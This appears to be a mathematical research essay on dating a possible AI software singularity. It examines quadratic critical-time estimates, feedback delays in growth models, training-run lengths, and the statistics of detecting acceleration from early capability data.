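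The justification resembles the one for the exponential carrying capacity. Given enough terms, the approximants provably recover a wide class of functions exactly, namely products of powers of polynomials. The pure hyperbola is the case with one factor.

With a single factor, however, this theory adds nothing to Dlog-Padé, a much older technique that *Analysis of series expansions for non-algebraic singularities* (2014) describes. Dlog-Padé takes the derivative of the logarithm of the series, which is $g$ for growth data, and approximates it by a ratio of two polynomials. The critical point is where the denominator reaches zero. If only $g$ and $g'$ are known, the simplest such ratio is $g/(1 - g't/g)$, and its denominator reaches zero at $t = g/g'$.

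The good record of factor approximants comes from longer series, so it is little evidence that the quadratic estimate is accurate. Gluzman and colleagues call the one-factor form "too simple" for complicated functions and start their tests with two factors. One test function, $\pi/(2\arccos x)$, becomes infinite at $x = 1$. The estimate of that point is 1.010 with two factors and 1.000 with three. They did not try the one-factor formula on this function, but it gives $\pi/2$, or about 1.571.

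The 2014 paper cites this record to support its formula, then uses the version that the earlier tests left out. It justifies this choice on the grounds that a quadratic realistically describes what one can learn from early data.

### The 2014 accuracy test

Yukalov and colleagues tested the estimate on the version of their model with gain and cooperation. They set $x_0 = 1$, varied $b$ from −0.0001 to −4, took $c_1$ and $c_2$ directly from the equation, and compared the estimates with the true critical times. The test involved no noise or fitting, so the errors come only from the choice of curve.

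The text says that the delay is longer than the critical time, but the printed numbers do not fit that case. During the first delay period the feedback stays at $e^{-bx_0}$, so differentiating the equation gives

$$c_2 = \frac{c_1}{2}\left(1 + 2x_0e^{-bx_0}\right).$$

The printed formula has $2 - bx_0$ in place of the 2. The extra term, $-bx_0$, appears only if the feedback responds to the growth of $x$ with zero delay.

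The printed critical times lead to the same conclusion. Without a delay, the time to infinity for $b = -1$ is

$$\int_1^\infty \frac{dx}{x + x^2e^{x}} \approx 0.124,$$

which is the printed value. The paper's own formula for a long delay gives 0.313. The integrals for $b = -0.1$ and $b = -2$ also reproduce the printed times, 0.501 and 0.035. So the table is a valid test of the quadratic estimate, but for an equation with no delay. This discrepancy is in the preprint. The *International Journal of Bifurcation and Chaos* published the paper by Yukalov and colleagues in 2014, and that version may correct it.

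The long-delay case has a short exact solution, so the test is easy to redo. With the corrected $c_2$, the quadratic estimate is $u = e^{bx_0}/x_0$, while the true critical time is $\ln(1 + u)$. The table shows the printed values for no delay and the recalculated values for long delay.

| $b$ | No delay: true | Estimate | Error | Long delay: true | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
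| −0.0001 | 0.692 | 1.00 | 45% | 0.693 | 1.000 | 44% |
| −0.1 | 0.501 | 0.823 | 64% | 0.644 | 0.905 | 40% |
| −0.5 | 0.249 | 0.404 | 62% | 0.474 | 0.607 | 28% |
| −1 | 0.124 | 0.184 | 48% | 0.313 | 0.368 | 17% |
| −2 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 29% | 0.127 | 0.135 | 7% |
| −3 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 20% | 0.0486 | 0.0498 | 2.5% |
| −4 | 0.0032 | 0.0037 | 14% | 0.0181 | 0.0183 | 0.9% |

For the case that the paper meant to test, then, the method does better than its authors reported. The estimate is still late every time, because $u$ is larger than $\ln(1 + u)$ for every positive $u$. For small $u$ the relative error is about $u/2$, so it fades quickly as the initial feedback gets stronger. (Delays between zero and the critical time need a separate calculation, since the feedback changes on the way.)

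The change in $\varepsilon$ over time explains the lateness better than the reason Yukalov and colleagues give, which is that a quadratic "necessarily underestimates the full strength of the nonlinear feedback". Their reason can't be the whole explanation, because the same quadratic gives the exact date for a hyperbola. Under gain and cooperation with a long delay, $\varepsilon$ starts below 1 and climbs towards 1 as the cooperative term comes to dominate. Without a delay it keeps rising beyond 1, because the exponential feedback strengthens as well, which is why the errors in the left half of the table are larger.

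Even within the 2014 model, the forecast can be early. Under loss with cooperation, $\varepsilon$ starts above 1 and falls towards it. The long-delay estimate is again $u$, but the true time is $-\ln(1 - u)$, which is longer. For $b = -0.25$ and $x_0 = 1$, the estimate is 0.78 and the singularity comes at 1.509, so the forecast is early by almost half the true time. Moving every estimate earlier to correct for lateness would make this one worse.

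### When the feedback starts small

Every case in the table starts with a cooperative term at least as large as the basic growth term. An early forecast of an AI takeoff would probably start from a much smaller feedback, where the long-delay formulas diverge.

The extreme case is $b = 5$ with $x_0 = 2$. Then $u = e^{10}/2$, so the quadratic estimate is 11,013, while the true critical time is 9.307. At the start, the cooperative term contributes less than one part in 10,000 of the growth, so the curve looks like an exponential, and its tiny acceleration puts the estimated date more than a thousand times too far away. The printed no-delay formula gives no date in this case.

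A power law is hard to distinguish from an exponential far from the critical time. Gluzman, Andersen and Sornette described this underlying problem in *Functional Renormalization Prediction of Rupture*, their work on breaking materials.

In the 2014 model, the growth rate has a constant part and a part due to feedback. The constant part cancels in $g/g'$, so the estimate is one divided by the feedback part alone. This leaves out the effect of the constant part, which also brings the singularity closer by raising $x$ to the level at which feedback dominates.

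In the earlier software example, human researchers supply the constant part and AI supplies the feedback. If the two contribute equally, the quadratic estimate is 13 months, while the true value is 9. If AI adds 10% to human progress, the estimate is 71 months and the true value is 17. If AI adds 1%, the estimate is almost 55 years and the true value is 30 months. The quadratic fit is therefore a poor early warning, because it overestimates the remaining time most when the feedback has only just begun.

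The estimate improves as the date approaches. If the true remaining time is $s$, in units of one over the constant growth rate, the estimated remaining time is $e^s - 1$. The estimate is within 10% of the true value once $s$ falls below about 0.19, when feedback contributes nearly five times as much to growth as the constant part. In the example where humans and AI start out equal, this happens about two and a half months before the singularity.

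### What more terms would add

One remedy is to fit a curve with a constant background growth rate as well as a hyperbolic part. This requires one more coefficient, the cubic one, which measures how fast the acceleration is changing. The estimated time becomes $2g'/g''$, which equals $2u/(2 + u)$ in the long-delay model with gain and cooperation. The cubic estimate is always a little early, so the true date lies between it and the quadratic estimate.

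For $u = 1$, the estimate improves from 44% too late to 4% too early. With one more coefficient, a two-factor approximant gives 0.690, compared with the true value of 0.693. In the software example with AI adding 10%, the cubic estimate is 12 months and the quadratic estimate is 71, while the true value is 17. That range is wide, but a forecaster who saw it would at least know not to rely on the 71-month estimate.

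For $b = 5$ and $x_0 = 2$, extra terms help far less. The cubic estimate is 2.0 and the two-factor estimate is 3.0, but the true time is 9.307. Even knowing the first four derivatives exactly doesn't give an accurate date, because the feedback becomes important only after $x$ has grown several thousandfold.

Adding terms doesn't always improve the estimate steadily either. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2025), in *Self-Similar Bridge between Regular and Critical Regions*, estimate the density at which the pressure of a fluid of hard discs becomes infinite. Density here is the share of the plane that the discs cover. The quadratic formula gives 0.887, the fourth-order formula gives 1.138, which is more than the whole plane, and the estimates settle near 0.994 only from the sixth order. If 0.994 is correct, the quadratic estimate is 11% too low and the fourth-order estimate is 14% too high.

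Even the settled value is above 0.907, the highest density at which equal discs can be packed. The estimates have converged on a singularity of the series that no real fluid of discs can reach. A more accurate critical date for an AI growth curve could likewise mark a singularity that the real system cannot reach.

In particle physics, *Hadronic tau decays at higher orders in QCD* (2026) tests Dlog-Padé methods on a related task, predicting the next coefficient of a series. With three known coefficients, the methods can represent only one singularity, and every version had an error of at least 42.6%. In a simplified form of the theory, one version was reliably accurate to within 10%, but only from order 4, 6, 11 or 12 onward, depending on the quantity. *Method of self-similar factor approximants* (2007) studies convergence up to the 20th order.

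Physicists can do this because they calculate the coefficients from theory. A forecaster has to estimate each one from data, and each higher derivative is more sensitive to measurement error. When the data give little more than a level and a slope, the 2025 paper by Yukalov and colleagues recommends a plain exponential, which has no critical date.

Knowing the equation can matter more than the number of terms in the series. Yukalova, Yukalov and Gluzman (2008), in *Self-similar factor approximants for evolution equations and boundary-value problems*, recover the exact solution of the logistic equation from a short series. But they first replace time with a variable they choose based on how the population approaches its ceiling. A forecaster who doesn't know whether AI progress has a ceiling, or where it is, can't make that substitution.

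### The choice of curve, scale and window

Even with the same three coefficients, the date depends on the formula used to extend them. Gluzman and Sornette's *Classification of Possible Finite-Time Singularities by Functional Renormalization* uses a different formula, whose basic version fixes the singularity's exponent at 1. With $x_0 = 1$, it gives a singularity only if $c_2$ exceeds about $0.632\,c_1^2$, while the 2014 formula requires only that $c_2$ exceed $0.5\,c_1^2$. For values in between, the 2014 formula gives a critical date, while the other has growth reach a maximum and then decline.

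Chan and colleagues' figures imply $c_2 = 0.695\,c_1^2$, so both methods give a date. The 2014 formula gives 16.65 months, and Gluzman and Sornette's basic formula gives 10.8 months. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.2 instead of 0.39, the basic formula would give a peak and a decline, even for data that follow a hyperbola exactly. Gluzman and Sornette stop fixing the exponent later in their paper, but three coefficients aren't enough to tell which version is right.

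The estimated date also depends on where the measurement scale puts zero. Changing the units of $x$, or replacing $x$ by its square or square root, leaves $g/g'$ unchanged, but moving the zero point changes it. For example, the hyperbola $x = 1/(1 - t/10)$ has its singularity at $t = 10$. Adding 1 to every value lowers the estimate made at $t = 0$ from 10 to 6.7. Subtracting 0.5 makes $g'$ zero at the start, as it is for an exponential, so there is no estimated date. The date estimated from a capability score with an arbitrary zero is therefore partly arbitrary.

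The starting point can also make the estimate misleading. Gluzman, Andersen and Sornette use a model of a crack whose length grows as $1/\cos t$ and becomes infinite at $t = 1.571$. The crack starts with zero speed, so $g$ is zero and the quadratic fit predicts an immediate break. Halfway to the true date, its estimate of the remaining time is still 36% too short. They avoid this problem by using $t^2$ as the variable, which they could choose because they knew the solution. Their estimates, which come from a different formula, improve from 1.414 to 1.59 and then 1.572 as they add terms.

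The errors in the 2014 table are for $c_1$ equal to the exact slope at time zero and $c_2$ equal to half the exact curvature there. A least-squares quadratic fitted to a stretch of data has slightly different coefficients, because it also fits later growth that the slope and curvature at time zero don't describe. It understates the initial slope and overstates the initial curvature, and both errors make the predicted date earlier.

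The effect is large. The hyperbola $1/(1 - t)$ has its singularity at $t = 1$. With perfect, closely spaced data covering the first tenth of the time to the singularity, the formula applied to the fitted coefficients gives 0.73. With data covering the first 30%, it gives 0.36, just after the data end. Both dates are too early, the opposite of the lateness in the 2014 table, and the second error is as large as the worst one there.

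It is also easy to avoid by calculating $g$ and $g'$ from the fitted quadratic at the middle of the data instead of the beginning, and adding $g/g'$ to that midpoint. For the same two windows, this gives dates within 0.3% of the true date.

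## Does a delay in the feedback move the critical date, hide it or abolish it?

A delay can move the critical date, hide it or abolish it, depending on which part of the feedback is delayed. In the 2014 model, the delay affects only the carrying capacity, and it can move or remove the critical date, often without leaving any trace in the early data. If all of the feedback is delayed by a fixed time, there is no critical date, although growth can still become extremely fast.

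### What the first delay period leaves open

Data from the first delay period determine neither $b$ nor the delay, yet different values of the two can lead to very different dates. To compare them, let $n = x/x_0$ be the growth since the start. With gain and cooperation, the equation becomes

$$n'(t) = n(t) + q\,n^2(t)\,e^{-bx_0\,(n(t-\tau)-1)},$$

where time is in units of one over the basic growth rate and $q$ is again the initial ratio of the cooperative term to the basic growth term. Until time $\tau$ the exponential equals 1, so $bx_0$ has no effect.

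In the earlier software example, AI and humans start out contributing equally and software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. If the delay is 2.6 months, then whatever $b$ is, software improves by 57% in that time and the quadratic estimate at the start is 13 months. But the critical date is at 6.6 months if $bx_0 = -1$ and at 9 months if $bx_0 = 0$, and there is none if $bx_0 = 5$.

The first sign of a difference is a kink in the growth rate when the delay ends. With $bx_0 = -1$, the growth rate starts rising 78% faster at that moment, without jumping. A forecaster would need to measure acceleration separately before and after the kink, which takes much better data than measuring growth.

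### Dates that move

For negative $b$, a shorter delay brings the singularity closer. Yukalov and colleagues give an example with gain and cooperation, where $b = -0.1$ and $x_0 = 2$. The critical time is 0.343 if the delay is long and 0.256, about a quarter earlier, if the delay is 0.01.

They state the opposite, that a delay shorter than the critical time makes the singularity later. That is true for positive $b$ but can't be for negative $b$. Once the delay has passed, the feedback responds to a value of $x$ above $x_0$, and with negative $b$ this makes the cooperative term stronger than it was during the first delay period. In their example with loss and cooperation, the singularity also comes earlier with a short delay than with a long one. With $b = -0.25$ and $x_0 = 1$, the critical time is 1.509 for a long delay and 1.223 for a delay of 0.1.

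In the first example, even a delay of 0.01 postpones the singularity by 8% from 0.237, its date with no delay. Yukalov and colleagues cite a theorem that the solution can stay close to the undelayed one over a range of short delays. Close to a singularity, though, the doubling time becomes shorter than any fixed delay, and the delay then starts to matter.

For negative $b$, the critical time always lies between its value with no delay and its value with a long delay. For $x_0 = 1$ and $b = -1$, these values are 0.124 and 0.313, so a forecaster who knew everything except the delay would still be uncertain about the date by a factor of 2.5.

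### Dates that vanish

For positive $b$, growth weakens the later feedback, so a singularity occurs only if it arrives before the feedback weakens too much. With $b = 5$ and $x_0 = 2$, a delay of 9.212 gives a singularity at time 9.655, but with a delay of 9.211, $x$ stays finite at every date. The two paths are identical until time 9.211, when $x$ has grown about 110,000-fold.

One can see where the threshold comes from by following the cooperative term's contribution to the growth rate, $w = x(t)\,e^{-5x(t-\tau)}$. It increases as $x$ grows and decreases as the past value of $x$ grows. At a time $s$ after the delay has passed, the past value is very nearly $2e^s$, which gives

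$$w' = w\,(1 + w - 10e^{s}).$$

The solution $w = 10e^s$ separates the two outcomes. If $w$ is above 10 when the delay ends, it goes to infinity, and if it is below 10, it eventually falls to zero. The value of $w$ when the delay ends is 10.04 for a delay of 9.212 and 9.93 for a delay of 9.211.

If the basic growth rate is 0.154 per month, the delay in this example is about five years, and the two delays differ by about five hours. Nobody could measure a delay that precisely. But the example is extreme, because most delays aren't near a threshold. With these parameters, every delay below 9.2117 removes the singularity, and every delay above 9.307 leaves it at exactly 9.307.

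Under loss and cooperation, the delay can produce more than two outcomes. The table shows results from Yukalov and colleagues for $b = 0.3$.

| Starting value | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | rises smoothly to 5.94 |
| 2 | 0.65 | oscillates, then settles at 5.94 |
| 2 | 0.68 | oscillates forever |
| 2 | 0.713278 | infinite at 3.967 |
| 2 | 10 | infinite at 2.42 |
| 7 | 0.1 | falls smoothly to 5.94 |
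| 7 | 0.6 | oscillates, then settles at 5.94 |
| 7 | 0.68 | oscillates forever |
| 7 | 0.8 | infinite at 18.09 |
| 7 | 20 | dies out |

With a starting value of 2, the threshold between lasting oscillation and a singularity lies at a delay of about 0.713277. Here the weakening of the feedback slows the growth of $x$. If it acts quickly, $x$ settles. If it acts late, $x$ overshoots and swings back. If it acts later still, $x$ becomes infinite before the weakening can stop it.

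Early measurements give no hint of this. For all the delays of 0.65 or more, a population starting at 2 follows the same path until time 0.65 and grows by only 10% along the way. A quadratic fit at time zero puts the singularity at 0.91 in all five cases. (The earlier figure of 2.28 came from the printed formula, which in effect assumes no delay.)

A forecast can also miss a singularity that does occur. Yukalov and colleagues expect none in the near future if $x$ is falling at the start, but a population that starts at 7 with a delay of 0.8 falls at first and still becomes infinite at time 18.09.

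### A step that looks like a singularity

The false dates that stepwise growth can produce under gain and competition come from the rising part of each step. The growth rate in this version is $g = 1 - x/K$, where $K$ is the current carrying capacity, and it changes at the speed

$$g' = (1-g)\left(\frac{K'}{K} - g\right).$$

So the growth rate rises whenever the capacity grows faster than $x$. This happens at the beginning of each step, because the capacity is then responding to the rapid growth of the previous step.

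With $b = 1$, $x_0 = 1$ and a delay of 20, $x$ has been near 2.72 for a while by time 20, when a new step begins. At time 20.5, the growth rate is 23% per unit of time and rising quickly, and the quadratic estimate puts a singularity 0.7 units away. The estimate increases to 2 units at time 21 and 6 units at time 21.5. By time 22, the growth rate is falling and there is no estimate. $x$ then levels off near 15 and stays there until after time 40.

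Something similar could happen in AI if a new type of chip or training method removed a bottleneck. Progress would accelerate until it approached the next bottleneck, and a fit to that stretch alone would give a critical date. A longer record would help. In the 2009 version of the model, Yukalov and colleagues found that stepwise growth is exponential on average, but each step lasts about as long as the delay, so a record must span several delays to show the average.

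### When all the feedback is delayed

In the research feedback equation, AI systems speed up research in proportion to their quality, but only after someone has trained and deployed them. Li and colleagues add this lag by letting research effort depend on software quality a time $D$ ago. How hard it is to find new ideas still depends on the present frontier:

$$A'(t) = c\,A(t)^{1-\beta}\,\big(kA(t-D)\big)^{\lambda}.$$

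They prove that for any fixed $D$ above zero, however small, this equation has no singularity, whatever the returns ratio $r$ is.

The proof uses a change of variable. If $P = A^{\beta}$, the factors containing the present value of $A$ cancel, leaving

$$P'(t) = C\,P(t-D)^{r},$$

where $C$ is a constant. From time 0 to $D$, the right-hand side depends only on values from before time 0, which are known and finite. Adding it up over that interval gives a finite $P$. This result then supplies the right-hand side for the interval from $D$ to $2D$, and so on. Every date lies in one of these intervals, and $P$ is finite in all of them. Li and colleagues also show that the singularity disappears if improvements arrive at random times.

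Growth is still very fast if $r$ is above 1. Over one delay, $P$ rises to roughly a constant times $P^r$, so its logarithm is multiplied by about $r$. In the long run, growth is double-exponential, and $\log A$ doubles every $D \ln 2/\ln r$. With $r = 1.386$, it doubles every 6.37 months if the delay is three months and every 2.12 months if the delay is one month.

It takes a while to reach that pace. Suppose software quality was growing at a steady 0.154 per month before AI took over all the research, and the delay is three months. In a numerical solution, quality has risen about 50-fold by month 16.65, when the equation without delay gives infinity, and its growth rate is 2.3 times the starting rate. The growth rate takes about three years to reach ten times its starting value, compared with 15 months without the delay. In this model, the delay has a large effect on the timing of a takeoff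 as well as on what happens at infinity.

### Why the 2014 model still blows up

This theorem does not apply to the 2014 model, because the model's squared term responds immediately. Li and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover systems that also have an instantaneous channel.

Delaying one of the two factors in the squared term is enough to remove the singularity. The growth rate under gain and cooperation is then

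$$\frac{x'(t)}{x(t)} = 1 + x(t-\tau)\,e^{-bx(t-\tau)},$$

and the same step-by-step argument shows that $x$ is finite at every date. During the first delay period the right-hand side is constant, so growth is exactly exponential and a quadratic fit gives no date.

This version can still grow extremely fast. With $b = 0$, $x_0 = 1$ and a delay of 1, $x$ is 7.4 at time 1, about 490 at time 2 and above $10^{30}$ at time 3. If the squared term were immediate, $x$ would become infinite at time 0.693. With the delay, $x$ never becomes infinite, but for most practical purposes the delay has only postponed the explosion by about two units of time.

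The theorem also requires every improvement to be delayed. Suppose that in Li and colleagues' equation, a fixed share $\phi$ of the automated researchers could be upgraded immediately. Effort would always be at least $\phi$ times what it would be without any delay, so if $r$ is above 1, the singularity returns and occurs no later than $16.65/\phi^{1.4}$ months. If half the researchers could be upgraded immediately, it would occur within 44 months.

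The same is true if the waiting times vary and some are close to zero. For example, suppose improvements spread through the workforce gradually, with a constant fraction of the remaining gap closing each month. Quality and effort then follow a pair of coupled equations with no dead time, and they blow up exactly when $r$ is above 1, even if the average wait is three months. So whether there is a singularity depends on the shortest delay in the parts of the process that can drive growth by themselves, not on the average delay.

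Any upgrade to an AI system takes some time, so the realistic question is how far the delay can shrink.

### The time around the loop

Ord answers this with a model in discrete rounds. Let $T_n$ be the time the $n$th trip around the feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time, and let $A_n$ be capability after that trip. Between rounds nothing changes. Infinitely many rounds must then fit into a finite time for capability to become infinite, so there is a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

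- The sum of all the $T_n$ is finite.
- $A_n$ grows without limit.

A singularity requires both conditions. If the generation time shrinks as $1/n$, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies capability by $2^A$. If it shrinks as $1/n^{1.01}$, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if round $n$ adds only $1/n$ to capability. How fast the rounds get shorter therefore matters much more than how much each one increases capability.

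A falling doubling time is therefore not enough to show that a singularity is coming. If every round takes three months but achieves more than the last, capability can double in a week, then in a day, then in an hour. The doubling time approaches zero while the generation time stays at three months, and no singularity occurs. Data on capability alone can't separate the doubling time from the generation time, so someone also has to record how long each round takes.

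Ord also considers delay equations like those above. A fixed delay rules out a singularity there too, but a delay that shrinks quickly enough allows one.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the first generation takes three months, each generation is 10% shorter than the last, and each improves capability by the same percentage. Infinitely many generations would then take 30 months in total, so the critical date is month 30. If no generation can take less than a week, the shortening stops after about 24 generations, in month 28. Growth then continues exponentially, at about 13 times its initial rate. Until month 28, the data would have fitted the singular curve.

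### A test from repeated estimates

Repeated quadratic estimates can help distinguish a singularity from double-exponential growth, because the estimated time remaining falls by one month per month in a true hyperbola but stays constant in a double exponential. In the delayed model, this estimate approaches $D/\ln r$. With a three-month delay and $r = 1.386$, the limit is 9.2 months, so a forecaster would eventually always predict a singularity about nine months ahead.

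The table compares three cases that all start with a growth rate of 0.154 per month. In the last column, human researchers supply constant growth and AI initially adds 10% through a squared term with no delay.

| Month of estimate | Hyperbolic growth, $\varepsilon = 0.39$ | All feedback delayed by three months | Immediate feedback, AI adds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 71 |
| 6 | 10.7 | 22 | 27 |
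| 12 | 4.7 | 19 | 7.5 |
| 24 | – | 14 | – |
| 36 | – | 11 | – |

The first two columns begin at the same value, so a single estimate at full automation can't distinguish a world with a singularity from one without. After six months the estimates differ by a factor of two. The delayed case also looks worse for a while, reaching almost 28 months in month 3, because until then the researchers' quality rises only at its old pace.

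In the last column, the estimated time falls by 44 months in the first six months. A fall that fast means that feedback is taking over from constant growth and the true date is much closer than the estimate, so an estimate of 71 months is no reason to dismiss the date as too distant to matter. In general, the estimated calendar date moves earlier if $\varepsilon$ is rising and later if it is falling.

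The test can't detect a brake that has not yet acted. In the example with $b = 5$, the quadratic estimate at time 9.211 is 0.10, and by then it has been falling quickly for a long time. That estimate is about 5% too high if the delay is 20, but if the delay is 9.211 there is no singularity. The table also uses exact growth rates, whereas in practice the estimates must be accurate enough to show a change of a few months.

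### How long the loop takes in AI research

The loops in Ord's examples take from seconds, for redesigning the software around an AI model, through months, for a better pretraining process, to decades, for a successor to the machines that now print the most advanced chips. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the AI model itself stays the same. If so, they could supply the immediate term in the 2014 model for a short time, but not long enough to reach a singularity.

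Training is the longest step in the software loop that seems hard to avoid. Chan and colleagues estimate that current runs take three months or more. They know of no direct evidence on how much such long steps would slow progress. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and more efficient training reaches a given capability sooner, but it is unclear how far either method can go.

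A rough research note from the organisation Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argues that retraining slows acceleration without stopping it, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model in half the time. In the note's central case, ignoring retraining, the pace of software progress doubles after about five doublings of software quality. Halving the training time as well takes one more doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer, with six doublings instead of five. In an aggressive case, retraining raises the number of doublings needed from one to two.

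This argument gives the opposite result to the theorem of Li and colleagues because the delay can shrink. If training speeds up as much as research does each time, the generation times form a geometric series and Ord's condition holds. The note assumes that developers can spread training over enough chips to achieve this, and says that retraining could otherwise slow progress much more.

A second calculation in the note starts when research is suddenly automated, with training runs still taking 100 days and software progress already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. In one version of the model, software becomes infinite after about 5 months if retraining is ignored and about 16 months if it is included. Shortening the initial training run to 30 days reduces the 16 months to 10. Across the other parameter values, retraining makes the process take roughly two to three and a half times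 as long.

This calculation still has a singularity, but for a different reason. The model divides computing power equally between research and continuous retraining, and better algorithms immediately make each further day of training more valuable. Training therefore acts like the gradual spread of improvements described above, with no minimum delay. If developers had to finish each model before it could help with the next, there would again be a minimum delay.

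Epoch AI estimated in 2025, from 38 large language models, that frontier training runs had lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). It expected this growth to stop around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense.

That limit exists because hardware and algorithms improve while a run is under way, so a developer who starts early gets more training time but uses older methods. If a run of length $L$ has to end on a given date, its effective size is proportional to $Le^{-gL}$, where $g$ is the combined growth rate of hardware and software efficiency. The effective size is largest when $L = 1/g$. Epoch AI's central figures, a threefold improvement in algorithms and a 1.35-fold improvement in hardware price-performance each year, give a best run length of 8.6 months, the same as its median estimate. If an explosion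 raised $g$, the best run length would be shorter.

If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would be about one month. Under hyperbolic growth driven by software, $1/g$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the time remaining, so developers who followed this rule would shorten their runs in proportion to the time left, which is roughly what a singularity requires. The past lengthening of training runs is therefore weak evidence that they would stay long once progress accelerated. It is better evidence of how long runs would be when the acceleration began, which matters in Forethought's calculations. Forethought considers an explosion within 10 months unlikely unless training runs have already become much shorter when full automation arrives, or improvements that need no retraining are large.

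Release dates suggest that some part of the loop has become faster. In March 2025, Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI documents from July 2026 about GPT-5.6 and from September 2026 about GPT-6 Astra. But a new release can be an improved version of an existing model, and work on successive models can overlap, so a two-month gap between releases doesn't mean that a generation takes two months.

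The hardware loop is slower, and its delays may be growing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the time between deciding to invest and having working chips. A trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030 on earlier trends, but around 2035 with the longer lead times. The slowdown applies mainly to a company's total stock of chips, so training runs could keep growing for a while by using a larger share of it.

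Ord's condition depends on the time from one improvement in AI research ability to the next improvement that depends on it, which none of these figures measures. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

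## How much early data does it take to tell acceleration from steady growth?

The quadratic estimate $g/g'$ depends on capability's growth rate, $g$, and on how fast that rate is rising, $g'$. A short early record is usually enough to estimate $g$ well, but estimating $g'$ well takes a much longer or more precise one. Until such a record is available, the data fit a singularity in the near future about as well as no singularity at all.

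### Why the length of the record matters so much

Suppose someone measures capability $N$ times at even intervals over a period $W$, and each value of $\log x$ has an independent random error with standard deviation $s$. (An $s$ of 0.1 means errors of about 10% in $x$.) It is convenient to fit the quadratic to $\log x$ instead of $x$, because its slope is then $g$ and its curvature is $g'$. At the middle of the record, the standard errors are about

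$$\text{SE}(g) \approx \frac{3.46\,s}{\sqrt{N}\,W}, \qquad \text{SE}(g') \approx \frac{26.8\,s}{\sqrt{N}\,W^2}.$$

On a log scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and acceleration shows up only as a bend in it. If the growth rate rises by $g'$ a year, the middle of the curve falls $g'W^2/8$ below the line between its ends, which is where the $W^2$ comes from. Halving the length of the record therefore cuts the bend to a quarter, while the errors stay the same size.

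Halving the standard error of $g'$ takes four times as many measurements over the same period, or the same number spread over a period 41% longer. If measurements are taken at a constant pace, doubling the length of the record also doubles their number, which divides the standard error by 5.7.

Suppose that in the middle of a three-year record, capability is growing at 1.386 a year, doubling every six months, and the growth rate is rising by 0.3 a year each year. The record has 20 measurements with $s = 0.4$. The quadratic estimate is $1.386/0.3$, or 4.6 years from the middle of the record. The standard error of $g$ is only 0.10, but the standard error of $g'$ is 0.27, almost as large as the rise itself. Over the whole record, the curve bends by 0.34, which is less than the typical error of a single measurement.

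The 95% range for the rise runs from −0.22 to 0.82. At the upper end, the singularity comes 1.7 years after the middle of the record, about two months after the last measurement. At zero, growth is exponential, and below zero it is slowing down, so there is no singularity in either case. The range therefore allows a singularity at any time from about two months after the last measurement, or none at all.

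If growth in this example is hyperbolic, one more year of measurements at the same pace would probably reveal the acceleration. The rise would then be about three standard errors above zero, with the singularity 2.1 years away. That would still be too little data to date the singularity precisely, because the 95% range would run from about five months to more than eight years after the last measurement.

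The same formula applies to the software example, in which AI does all the research from month 0 and the critical date is 16.65 months away. Suppose someone measures software quality twice a month and wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. After six months, with about 11 months left, measurement errors can be at most about 2%. The limit rises to about 8% after nine months and about 24% after twelve, but by then fewer than five months remain.

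### Why the range for the date has no upper end

The date is the ratio $g/g'$, and the data can't rule out a denominator of zero. Fieller worked out the correct confidence range for such ratios in the mid-20th century. With $g'$ on the horizontal axis and $g$ on the vertical axis, the estimated date is the slope of the line from the origin to the measured point. Measurement error surrounds that point with an ellipse, and the range of dates is the set of slopes of all lines from the origin that meet the ellipse. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) proves that this construction gives exactly Fieller's ranges.

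If the ellipse lies to the right of the vertical axis, all the slopes are finite. If it crosses the axis, one line is vertical, with infinite slope, and others have negative slopes. In the invented example, the range contains every date more than 1.7 years after the middle of the record and every date more than 6.2 years before it. The past dates correspond to slowing growth, where the doubling time is increasing and would reach zero if extrapolated backwards in a straight line. If the ellipse contains the origin, the data exclude no dates.

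With many common methods, this problem is easy to miss. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007), a guide to the statistics of ratios, discusses the usual approximation, which treats the ratio as a linear function of its two parts. In the example, this approximation gives 4.6 years plus or minus 8.1, which wrongly rules out "never" and every date after 12.7 years. Gleser and Hwang proved that if a method always gives a finite range, its true confidence level can fall arbitrarily far below the stated one. The standard bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, has the same weakness.

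Publishing a date only when the acceleration is statistically significant biases the published dates toward being too early. If many forecasters repeated the measurements in the example with fresh errors, about 20% of them would find a significant rise. Nearly all of those would put the singularity less than 2.7 years from the middle of the record, although the true figure is 4.6, because only fits that overstate the acceleration pass the test. Their 95% ranges would contain the true date about 88% of the time, or about 23% of the time if the true rise were 0.03 instead of 0.3.

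Averaging several date estimates doesn't help either. Suppose two fits give the same growth rate of 1.386, but one gives a rise of 0.6 and the other 0.01. Their dates are 2.3 and 139 years away, which average to about 70 years. Averaging the rises first gives 0.305 and a date 4.5 years away, which is much more sensible. Franz explains that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no mean or variance, because values of the denominator close to zero contribute too much. In the extreme case where the numerator and denominator are independent noise around zero, the average of a thousand ratios is no more informative than one of them.

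### Errors that don't average out

The standard errors above assume that measurement errors are independent. Real records also drift away from their trend for years at a time, which can look like acceleration. Sea level is a good test case because researchers have long used quadratic fits to look for acceleration in it.

Haigh, Wahl and colleagues (2014), in *Timescales for detecting a significant acceleration in sea level rise*, examined records from ten tide gauges, their average and a reconstruction of the global mean. They rarely found statistically significant acceleration in a single gauge with less than about 130 years of data. The full records from New York and Brest show significant acceleration, but it is no longer significant if the fit starts in 1880 or 1900. Even in the global reconstruction, the sign of the acceleration depends on the start date for periods shorter than about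 90 years.

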